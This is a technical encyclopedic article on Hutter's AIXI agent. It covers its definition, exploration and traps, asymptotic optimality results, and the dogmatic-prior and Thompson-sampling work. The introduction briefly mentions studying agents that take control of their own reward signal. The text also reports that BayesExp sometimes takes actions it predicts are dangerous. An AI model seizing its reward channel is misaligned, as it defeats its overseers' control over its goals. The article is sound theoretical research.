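# AIXI and reward-maximising universal agents: behaviour among other agents, in environments with irreversible outcomes, and the choice between reward and truth

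## How AIXI is defined

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in a world it knows nothing about in advance, except that some computer program could reproduce the world's behaviour. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, under the name AIξ (ξ is the Greek letter xi). The model combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best series of actions for an agent that already knows the odds of every outcome. Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, gives odds for data from an unknown source. AIXI uses Solomonoff's odds in place of the true odds that decision theory requires, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

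No computer can run AIXI, as Hutter acknowledged from the start, but it is useful as a definition. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) remarks that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would leave driving a car as hard as before, because nobody has stated exactly what the driving problem is. He proposes AIXI as an exact statement that covers all problems at once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, still takes AIXI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence, which real systems could approach but never reach.

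An exact definition also lets theorists prove where such an agent fails. Since 2000 they have studied what it does when mistakes are permanent, when other learning agents share its environment, and when it can take control of its own reward signal. Some have designed variants of AIXI that seek knowledge instead of reward, or that only predict.

### Actions, observations and rewards

At each step *t*, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment then returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. Leike's doctoral thesis on AIXI and its variants, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot. Its actions move its motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached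 a goal.

The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept after every history and action. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the field that studies learning from rewards, assumes a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation and action determine the probabilities of the next percept. Hutter's setting drops that assumption, so the next percept may depend on an action the agent took a million steps earlier.

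Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited tape) that share two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot see. The setup is symmetrical except for reward, which passes only from the environment to the agent. Hutter justifies this on practical grounds, since people will eventually be the environment and want to dictate what counts as good.

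By convention, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts. A larger assumption is that the agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and notes that it suits a program playing chess, whereas a real robot's computer is a physical part of the world that the robot acts on.

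### Discounting and the value function

An agent that maximises reward needs a way to compare streams of reward, but over an endless future the sum may be infinite. One remedy is to give the agent a fixed lifetime that ends at step *m*. The other is discounting, which gives the reward at each step *k* a weight $\gamma_k$, with the weights adding up to a finite total. In geometric discounting, each step's weight is a constant fraction of the previous step's. If the fraction is 0.99, all but 1% of the weight falls within the next 459 steps, and this window, called the effective horizon, stays the same length as the agent ages. Under other schemes, such as weights of $1/k^2$, the window grows in proportion to the agent's age. Decision theory does not determine which of these schemes to use.

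The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history *h* that leads up to step *t*, is the discounted reward that the policy can expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\gamma_t r_t+\gamma_{t+1}r_{t+1}+\cdots \,\Big|\, h\Bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that may happen when π acts in ν, and $\Gamma_t$ is the total weight of all steps from *t* onward. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so 0.5 means half of the best conceivable reward.

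An agent that knows its environment can find the best policy by working backwards. At the last step, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward. At the step before, it is the one with the highest expected sum of the immediate reward and the reward the last step will then yield, and so on back to the present. The calculation alternates between maximising over the agent's own actions and averaging over percepts, which the agent does not control.

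### Programs as hypotheses

AIXI's environment is unknown, so AIXI treats every program as a candidate description of it. A universal Turing machine *U*, which can run any program written for any other Turing machine, takes a program *q* and the agent's actions as input and outputs a sequence of percepts. Each program is therefore a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to those actions.

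The candidates also need starting weights. Suppose someone wrote a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular 3-bit program would turn up with probability 1/8, and a particular 5-bit program with probability 1/32. A program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ therefore gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, which halves with every extra bit. These weights form the universal prior, which follows Epicurus in excluding no computable hypothesis and Ockham in favouring simple ones. Equivalently, the prior can give each environment ν a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for it. Because some programs stop producing output partway through, the resulting probabilities can add up to less than 1. Such an assignment is called a semimeasure, and later work interprets the missing probability as the chance that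 the agent dies.

Weighted together, the candidates form one combined forecast, the Bayesian mixture ξ:

$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_t\mid a_1\ldots a_t)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_1\ldots e_t\mid a_1\ldots a_t)$$

After each percept, Bayes's rule multiplies the weight of every environment by the probability that environment gave to the percept, then rescales the weights. If a deterministic program predicted a different percept, its weight drops to zero permanently. A stochastic environment that gave the percept a low but nonzero probability loses weight but keeps some. The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, using the current weights.

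### Solomonoff's error bound

The case for this prior rests on Solomonoff's results about prediction. Suppose a program of length $\ell$ generates a sequence of bits, and a predictor that only watches the sequence always guesses the bit that the mixture makes more probable. Whenever the guess is wrong, the mixture had given the true bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the whole true sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below $2^{-\ell}$, because the generating program alone contributes that much, so the predictor makes at most $\ell$ mistakes. If the program is 100 bits long, the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

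Random sequences need a different measure of error, because no one can predict a fair coin. For these, the difference between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all steps and averaged over outcomes, is finite. It is at most $K(\nu)$ bits when measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between forecasts. Leike also bounds how many more wrong guesses the mixture makes than a predictor that knows the true probabilities. This excess may keep growing, but only with the square root of the number of errors the informed predictor makes.

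The bound limits how many mistakes the predictor makes, but not when it makes them. Leike adds that the mixture's confidence in the correct next symbol approaches certainty more slowly than any computable rate. The choice of the machine *U* also matters. Switching to another machine changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two, but this constant can be large. For a predictor, this means a fixed number of extra mistakes, but an agent may be unable to recover from even one.

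### The equation

With these parts in place, the whole model fits in one line. At step *t*, with the history so far fixed, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\bigl[r_t+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It reads most easily from the right.

The last sum adds the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of every program *q* that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, makes the machine *U* print the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. These include the percepts AIXI has already received, so a program that does not reproduce those contributes nothing. Excluding such programs has the same effect as updating by Bayes's rule. The usual rescaling is left out because it would multiply the score of every action by the same number. The sum includes only deterministic programs, but Wood and colleagues proved in 2011 that it can give the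 same mixture as a sum over all the environments that involve chance.

The bracketed term is the total reward from now until the last step *m*. A discounted version multiplies each reward by a weight $\gamma_k$ and lets *m* go to infinity.

The alternating sums and maxima to the left come from decision theory. Each sum averages over possible percepts, and each maximum picks the best action in response. They are nested in the order of events, so a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. The arg max at the far left returns the action with the highest score.

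*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) lists the people behind AIXI's ingredients. In the definition, Bellman corresponds to the alternation of maximum and average, Turing to *U*, Epicurus to the sum over all programs, Ockham and Kolmogorov to the weighting by length, Bayes to the conditioning on the past, and Solomonoff to the prior that combines the last few.

Someone still has to choose AIXI's machine *U* and its horizon or discount, and both choices can change what the agent does, so Hutter's description of the theory as parameter-free is only nearly true. The equation contains no separate instruction to explore. AIXI takes an action to learn from it exactly when the expected gain in later reward exceeds the reward given up, and Genewein and colleagues point out that it stops exploring once it is sure enough. They also explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense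 that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average under the universal prior, though it does not collect the most reward in every environment. Stronger claims of optimality have mostly failed.

### A worked example

A simplified example replaces the infinite list of programs with two, for environments called Poor and Rich. In both environments, action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B always gives 0 in Poor and always gives 1 in Rich. The program for Poor has 3 bits and the program for Rich has 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 for Poor and 0.2 for Rich.

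Suppose that *n* steps remain. An agent that always takes A collects 0.5*n*. An agent that tries B once learns which environment it is in. In Rich it keeps taking B and ends with *n*. In Poor it gets nothing on the first step, switches to A, and ends with 0.5(*n* − 1). The weighted average is 0.2*n* + 0.8 × 0.5(*n* − 1), or 0.6*n* − 0.4. This is more than 0.5*n* only if *n* is greater than 4.

Suppose the only change is that B in Poor now leads to a state the agent can't leave, where every action gives a reward of 0. Trying B then yields *n* in Rich and 0 in Poor. The average is 0.2*n*, which is less than 0.5*n* for every *n*.

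| Steps remaining | Always A | Try B once, mistake reversible | Try B once, B a trap in Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 | 20.0 |

Discounting has the same effect as a finite lifetime. With geometric discounting and no last step, the reversible trial is worthwhile when the discount factor is above 0.75. Below that, future rewards have too little weight to make up for the lost step.

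An agent that knew from the start which environment it was in would average 0.6*n*. An agent that has to find out averages 0.4 less. This loss stays fixed while the benefit of finding out grows with *n*, so exploring is worthwhile over a long life if the agent can undo its mistakes.

Action A gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, so the agent learns nothing from taking it, and the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 however often it does. If AIXI starts with three steps left, it takes A three times, and in Rich it passes up double the reward without ever finding out. Solomonoff's bound doesn't help here, because the agent already predicts every percept correctly and is ignorant only about an action it never takes.

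The program lengths depend on the machine. On another universal machine, the program for Rich could have 3 bits and the program for Poor 5, which would swap the weights. With the trap in place, taking B would then be worth 0.8*n* against 0.5*n*, so the agent would take it on the first step. If the environment is Poor, the agent earns nothing from then on. Both this agent and the original one are Bayes-optimal, meaning that each acts in the best way given its own beliefs, and neither received an observation before the decisive step that could have corrected those beliefs.

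### Traps and ergodic environments

A trap is a part of the environment that the agent cannot leave and in which reward is low. For example, a robot that drives off a cliff is in a trap. An ergodic environment has no traps, because the agent can reach every state from every other, so no mistake is permanent. Leike uses a slightly stricter formal definition, in which a decision process is ergodic if every policy gets from any state to any other in a finite expected number of steps. He calls a process weakly communicating if, for each pair of states, at least one policy does this. A maze without one-way doors is weakly communicating but not ergodic, because an agent that walks into the same wall forever never reaches the rest of the maze.

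Results about learning from reward often assume, in one of these two forms, that the environment has no traps. The assumption makes trial and error safe, because the agent can always return and use what it has learned. Hutter's class contains every computable environment, including those with traps of every kind, and AIXI has no advance information about where the traps are except its prior.

### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

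The same ingredients give a way to score any agent, AIXI or not. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

The score of a policy π is a weighted sum of the values it achieves in all computable environments, counted from the first step, with simpler environments given more weight. In the two-environment example with ten steps to go and no trap, the policy that always takes A scores 0.50 per step and the policy that tries B scores 0.56.

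This sum is the value of π in the mixture ξ before any interaction, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises that value. AIXI therefore has the highest possible score by definition, not because a test found it to be intelligent. Justifying the measure requires showing that the sum over environments matches what people mean by "intelligence".

Genewein and colleagues use the score as a scale, not as a test that anyone could run. They place human-level AI somewhere along it, superintelligence well beyond that, and AIXI at the end. They caution that AIXI is a learning procedure, so among existing systems it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same training data. On a narrow set of tasks, a specialised method may well do better than AIXI, whose advantage emerges as the set widens.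 They also record the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a machine that has to be useful in this one. The objection has force, because the weights depend on program lengths on a reference machine that somebody picked, and few of the environments in the sum resemble anything a person would care about.

### Why no computer can run it

The last sum in the equation requires a list of all programs that reproduce the history, and finding them would mean running every program. Some programs run for a very long time before they print the next percept, and some run forever and print nothing. Turing showed that no algorithm can tell these cases apart for every program. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of each probability in the mixture towards its true value, but one never knows how far below that value the estimate still is.

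Hutter described AIXI in 2003 as "only asymptotically computable", which suggests a procedure whose answers eventually settle on the right one. Leike later proved that no such procedure exists for AIXI. Its action depends on comparing values that one can only estimate, and when two actions are nearly tied, the one that looks better may keep changing as the estimates improve. An agent that accepts any action within some small margin of the best avoids this problem. Leike showed that such agents are computable in the limit, though still not in any fixed amount of time.

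Hutter's own remedy was a cut-down agent, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length *l* and allows each of them time *t* per step. Its computation time is of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$. For programs of 100 bits, which is far too short for most useful software, $2^l$ exceeds a million trillion trillion. More practical approximations narrow the class of environments and sample possible futures instead of listing them all. Hutter reports that one of these, published by Veness and colleagues in 2011, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified poker by trial and error without knowing the rules. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2016) presents small versions of AIXI and several rivals that run in a web browser and search a grid of tiles for one that dispenses reward.

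AIXI considers every computable environment but is not itself computable. As Genewein and colleagues note, it therefore falls outside its own class of hypotheses, so no program on its list describes a world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI.

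## What AIXI was proved to achieve, and how the claims weakened (2000–2016)

By definition, AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own prior. This does not establish how well it does in the environment it actually faces. In 2002, Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proved two theorems that seemed to answer this question. They cover every Bayes-optimal agent whose prior gives positive weight to each environment in some class. For AIXI, that class contains all computable environments. It later became clear that one theorem does not apply to so large a class, and that the property the other proves for AIXI holds for every policy.

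### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy earns at least as much in every environment of the class and strictly more in at least one. In the worked example, action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B gives 0 in Poor and 1 in Rich. Over ten steps, a policy that always takes B earns 0 in Poor and 10 in Rich. A policy that tries B once, and switches to A if the reward is 0, earns 4.5 in Poor and 10 in Rich, so always taking B is not Pareto-optimal. Always taking A is Pareto-optimal, because it earns 5 in Poor and every other policy earns less there.

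Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal policy is always Pareto optimal. If another policy did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, its weighted average would be higher, because every environment has positive weight. But this is impossible, because a Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average by definition.

Hutter also proved that the Bayes-optimal policy satisfies a refinement called balanced Pareto optimality. Another policy may score higher in some environments, but its weighted gains there never exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. In the example, always taking A scores 0.5 more than trying B once in Poor, and 5 less in Rich. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the gain is 0.4 and the loss is 1. A policy is balanced Pareto-optimal exactly when it has the highest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence score.

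### The self-optimising theorem

The second theorem gave a stronger guarantee. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its average reward per step approaches what an agent that knew the environment from the start would get. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too.

The proof compares losses. Let $L_\nu$ be the reward per step that a policy gives up in environment ν because it does not know ν in advance. If μ is the true environment, then

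$$w(\mu)\,L_\mu(\text{Bayes})\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,L_\nu(\text{Bayes})\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,L_\nu(\text{rival})$$

The first step holds because losses are never negative, so one term cannot exceed the whole sum. The second step holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted reward and therefore the lowest weighted loss. If the rival's losses shrink to zero in every environment, the sum on the right shrinks to zero, and so does the Bayes-optimal policy's loss in the true environment. The bound on that loss is the sum on the right divided by $w(\mu)$, so the guarantee can be slow to take effect. Dividing by a weight of $2^{-100}$, for example, multiplies the sum by about $10^{30}$.

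The theorem is useful only for a class of environments in which some single policy succeeds everywhere. Hutter's example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, and to count as ergodic under his definition, a process only needs one policy that visits every state again and again. A crude policy succeeds throughout this class. Over a lifetime of *m* steps, it acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, uses the results to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. If *m* is a million, the random phase takes 10,000 steps, or 1% of the lifetime, and the typical error of an estimate based on 10,000 samples is also about 1%. Both percentages shrink as *m* grows. Mistakes in the random phase do no lasting damage because these environments have no traps.

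For an agent that discounts future rewards, Hutter also had to assume that the effective horizon, the window that holds nearly all the discount weight, grows without limit as the agent ages. Otherwise the random phase cannot be both long enough to learn from and short enough to be negligible. Weights of $1/k^2$ satisfy this condition, but geometric discounting, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, does not.

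The Poor and Rich environments show the difference. Both actions are always available, so each environment is an ergodic process with a single state. With geometric discounting by a factor of 0.5, the Bayes-optimal agent values a trial of B at 0.4 and staying with A at 0.5. The comparison is the same at every later step, so it never tries B. With discount weights of $1/k^2$, the agent becomes more patient as it ages. It takes A six times, then tries B, and from then on acts as well as an agent that knew the environment.

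### Heaven or hell

AIXI's class of environments contains far more than ergodic processes. It includes two environments in which the first action determines every later reward. In one, action A leads to heaven (a reward of 1 at every later step) and action B leads to hell (a reward of 0 at every later step). In the other, A leads to hell and B to heaven.

An agent that knew which environment it was in would earn a reward of 1 per step in both. An agent that does not know must choose before it has any evidence, and it cannot reverse the choice later. If it takes A, it earns nothing for ever in the second environment, and if it takes B, it earns nothing for ever in the first. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0.5 per step in each. No amount of intelligence or computing power would improve its choice.

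Both environments have very short programs, so removing a few exotic cases from the class would not exclude them. No policy is self-optimising in the class of all computable environments, so Hutter's theorem is correct but does not apply to AIXI in that class.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

If no agent can avoid an unlucky first step, it seems fairer to judge agents by what they do afterwards. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined two such standards in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Both use the gap, at each step, between the value of the agent's policy and the best value any policy could still achieve from that point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may keep making serious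 mistakes forever, if they become rare enough.

Under both standards, an agent can fall into a trap and still count as optimal. An agent that enters hell earns 0 from then on, but so would any other agent in its place, so the gap is zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and consider it unavoidable for agents that learn in environments with traps.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was at least weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that it is not. The result also covers agents with an infinite horizon and any other prior fixed in advance. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the central idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

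The agent with a discount factor of 0.5 shows a simple form of the failure. If the true environment is Rich, it receives 0.5 per step for ever when it could receive 1, so the average gap stays at 0.5. AIXI considers many more possibilities and may explore at first, but a series of disappointing trials lowers the expected benefit of the next one. If it stops trying B for good after 200 steps, it will behave identically in an environment where B never gives a reward and in one where B gives a reward of 1 from step 1,000 onwards.

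Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, because people usually assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploration against reward in a principled way. AIXI balances them correctly according to its own beliefs, but once it stops trying an action, it cannot find out that those beliefs are wrong.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1. This is on-policy learning, in which the agent learns the consequences of what it does. Off-policy learning means following one policy while learning the value of another, usually the best one. AIXI has no general guarantee of off-policy learning, so the agent that always takes A in Rich can predict the results of A perfectly and never learn what reward B gives.

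The main difference between AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor is that AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. A sequence predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so every wrong belief that matters eventually leads to a mistake and loses weight. Leike notes a similar trade-off in practical reinforcement learning. Off-policy methods are harder to make work but use data more efficiently, because they can keep samples that an older policy gathered.

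### Why strong asymptotic optimality fails for deterministic agents

Orseau's result concerned Bayesian agents. Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent, Bayesian or not, could do better in the class of deterministic computable environments. They found that no agent could meet the strong standard in that class, for any computable discount function.

In the first environment of their proof, the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must end up taking "up" nearly all the time. After some step *T*, it can never again take "down" for a long unbroken run, because the value of its policy at the start of the run would be well below 0.5. With a geometric discount factor of 0.99, the run it must avoid is 29 steps long.

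The second environment is identical until step *T*. After that, taking "down" 29 times in a row opens the lock, and "down" gives a reward of 1 from then on. The agent never does this, so it receives the same rewards and behaves the same way in both environments. The value of its policy stays at or below 0.5, while a policy that goes down, opens the lock and stays there has a value of at least 0.75, so the gap never closes.

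No deterministic computable agent meets even the weak standard. For any such agent, there is an environment that calculates the agent's next action and gives a reward of 1 for every action except that one. The agent therefore always receives 0 when it could have received 1. Lattimore and Hutter are not very worried about this in practice, because the environment must be about as complex as the agent and designed to defeat it. They add that an environment containing another learning agent might lead to an arms race in complexity.

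### An agent that meets the weak standard

With geometric discounting, an incomputable agent can meet the weak standard. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and picks the first that fits the history so far. Most of the time it follows the best policy for that environment. But at each step *k*, it has a 1/*k* chance of starting a burst of log *k* random actions. If the logarithm is natural, the agent spends roughly a hundred of its first million steps on these bursts, so their effect on its average reward disappears over time.

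The bursts are still enough. The agent can change its choice of environment only finitely often, because each change moves it further down the list and it can never pass the true environment. If it settles on a false environment whose best policy keeps doing badly, infinitely many bursts begin when a better policy is available. Once the bursts are longer than the effective horizon, each has the same small chance of matching that better policy step for step. With probability 1, a burst eventually does, the false environment makes a wrong prediction, and the agent drops it.

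Occasional single random actions would not be enough, because a lock may need a long run of exploratory actions. The discounting matters for the same reason. With weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so a lock may require an agent of age *t* to go down for another *t* steps. An agent that does this infinitely often performs too poorly on average, but otherwise it will miss some locks. Lattimore and Hutter proved that with these weights no policy, computable or not, meets even the weak standard.

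Hutter's guarantee for ergodic processes thus requires growing horizons, but these can make success impossible in the class of all computable environments. Patience makes exploration worthwhile for a Bayesian agent, although a patient agent can also lose more when an opportunity takes half a lifetime to discover.

### A later correction

Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility result for the strong standard does not cover agents that act at random, because they defined a policy as a function that returns one action for each history. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) found an agent that uses randomness to choose actions and meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. The agent's horizon must stay bounded as it ages, as it does with geometric discounting.

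For each possible length, their agent, Inq, plans the "expedition" that would teach it the most about its environment. It takes the next step of each expedition with a small probability, which falls to zero as the expected information gain does. The lock argument fails because Inq can always leave a run of 29 "downs" possible while making it less and less likely, at a rate tied to how much it could still learn.

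Inq also decides again at each step whether to continue an expedition, so it never commits to finishing one. If it committed to long expeditions, the value of its policy would fall sharply each time it set out, and this would happen infinitely often. Lattimore and Hutter's bursts have this effect, which is why their agent is optimal only on average.

### The dogmatic prior

Orseau had shown that AIXI fails in some environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of universal Turing machine can make it fail from the first step in almost any environment. Changing the machine can increase the total error of Solomonoff's predictor by only a bounded amount, but AIXI has no similar guarantee.

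Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and any universal mixture ξ. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays 0 for ever. Now mix the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal prior, because it includes ξ and so gives every computable environment some weight. With ε = 0.01, the agent puts about 99% of its belief in ν. If it departs from π, it expects at most 1% of the best possible reward, so it follows π as long as it expects π to yield more than 0.01.

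Experience does not correct this belief. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept, so Bayes's rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. The agent could distinguish them only by departing from π, but it believes that departing leads to hell. It departs only if the reward it expects from following π falls close to zero, because it then has little to lose.

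Leike and Hutter give several consequences. AIXI can keep pulling one arm of a slot machine forever if that arm's average payout is above zero, even if other arms pay more. In a Markov decision process, it can keep circling any loop that gives some reward. If its task is to predict bits and π gets every third bit right, AIXI also gets a third of them right, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids these failures because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choices. A Bayes-optimal agent with a growing horizon also avoids them if its class contains only ergodic decision processes, which have no hell.

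The construction also undermines the Legg–Hutter measure. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another machine. An unmodified AIXI also scores close to 0 if the measure gives nearly all its weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. Any policy that starts differently then scores close to 1. Every computable policy, including "do nothing", scores close to the maximum under some universal prior.

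### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter found a universal prior under which all policies are equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The universal machine that defines this prior reads the first *m* bits of each program as a mask. It flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1, then passes the resulting actions to the rest of the program.

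With a lifetime of two steps, the masks are 00, 01, 10 and 11, all with the same weight. If the agent takes action 0 and then action 1, the four masks turn this pair into 01, 00, 11 and 10. If it takes any other pair, the same four results appear in a different order. The expected reward under the mixture is therefore the same whatever the agent does. Every policy is optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how its designer chose to break ties.

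This result has narrower conditions than the one for the dogmatic prior. The machine must be built for one particular lifetime and has no programs shorter than *m* bits. The proof no longer works if the agent's lifetime increases but the machine stays the same. Leike and Hutter call such a machine unnatural.

### Pareto optimality becomes trivial

Hutter's other theorem was that AIXI is Pareto-optimal under any universal prior, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments.

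In the class that contained only Poor and Rich, always taking B failed the test because trying B once did better in Poor and equally well in Rich. The full class contains another environment, in which the first B gives reward 0, a second B leads to heaven and a switch to A leads to hell. Trying B once does worse there, so it no longer does at least as well as always taking B in every environment. For any policy and any rival that acts differently, the same method gives an environment in which the policy does better than the rival. The environment reproduces a history after which the two act differently, then rewards the first policy's action for ever and punishes all others. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Defining one takes only a short stretch of history and one action, so it is computable even if the policy it favours is not.

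Hutter had presented Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. It remains one, but it doesn't exclude any agent. Leike and Hutter concluded that no known optimality result for AIXI, including those Hutter had proved in 2002, was both non-trivial and independent of the chosen machine.

### BayesExp and Thompson sampling

These failures all occur because a discounting Bayesian agent has to start collecting reward before it has learned enough to correct its prior. The obvious fix is to make the agent explore more than is optimal by its own estimates.

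BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in his 2013 thesis, acts like AIXI most of the time but adds bursts of exploration to gather information. It meets the weak standard in all computable environments, whichever universal machine its prior uses. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must sometimes take actions that, by its own predictions, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Later work examines whether any agent can explore enough to meet such standards and survive.

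In 2016, Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proposed another repair, using Thompson sampling, an old method from statistics. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the two-environment example, each draw has a 20% chance of being Rich, in which case the agent tries B. If the true environment is Rich, the chance that the agent has not tried B after 20 draws is about 1%.

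Thompson sampling works in general because, with probability 1, the true environment's weight does not approach zero. The agent therefore keeps drawing that environment and following a policy that is best for it. Leike uses this to prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in computable environments that involve chance. Cohen and colleagues classify the result as weak, not strong, asymptotic optimality. Leike also uses Thompson sampling for several agents that learn about one another.

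Asymptotic guarantees do not imply good early performance. In Aslanides's search task on a ten-by-ten grid, none of 50 runs of Thompson sampling found the reward dispenser within the first 50 steps, and the method took far longer to start performing well than an approximation of AIXI. A Thompson sampler that draws the wrong environment walks all the way to a tile where there is probably nothing, while the Bayesian agent considers all the tiles at once. Thompson sampling still did better than the standard Q-learning algorithm with random exploration. However, the experiment gave the Bayesian agent a sensible prior, and the theoretical case for Thompson sampling depends on situations where the prior is not sensible.

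### Recoverability and regret

Asymptotic optimality does not count the reward an agent loses along the way. Regret measures this loss as the difference between the total reward the best policy would have collected from the first step and the total the agent did collect. An agent that chooses hell at the first step loses 1 at every later step, so its regret grows in proportion to time, although it is asymptotically optimal. Learning theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

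Sublinear regret is possible in ergodic decision processes. Leike cites a 2009 algorithm whose regret bound grows with the square root of time, ignoring logarithmic factors. A run 100 times longer has a bound about ten times larger, so the bound on average loss per step falls to about a tenth. The bound also increases with the number of states and the number of steps needed to get from one state to another.

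Leike connects the two standards through an assumption he calls recoverability. Roughly, an environment is recoverable if, in the long run, an agent that has made mistakes still has prospects as good as if it had acted optimally from the start. In such environments, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret. Heaven and hell violate the assumption as badly as possible. Leike's result extends the older guarantees to a much wider range of environments, because it does not require a Markov decision process. But it assumes that the environment has no traps, and an agent cannot test that assumption without risking falling into one.

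### The dispute over the prior

One defence of AIXI is that its optimality never depended on these guarantees. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as optimal by definition, and they regard the universal prior as derived from first principles in algorithmic information theory rather than chosen arbitrarily. They also note that theorists often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, because translating between machines adds only a constant.

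*Universal Intelligence* (2007), which presented Legg and Hutter's measure, argues for weighting environments by simplicity. When experience does not settle a question, an agent must rely on some assumption about the world, and intelligence tests treat the simplest continuation of a pattern as the right answer. This supports a general preference for simple hypotheses but does not determine which machine to use for measuring simplicity. The dogmatic prior gives its hellish environment a weight of one half, the weight of a one-bit program, so on a suitable machine that environment is among the simplest.

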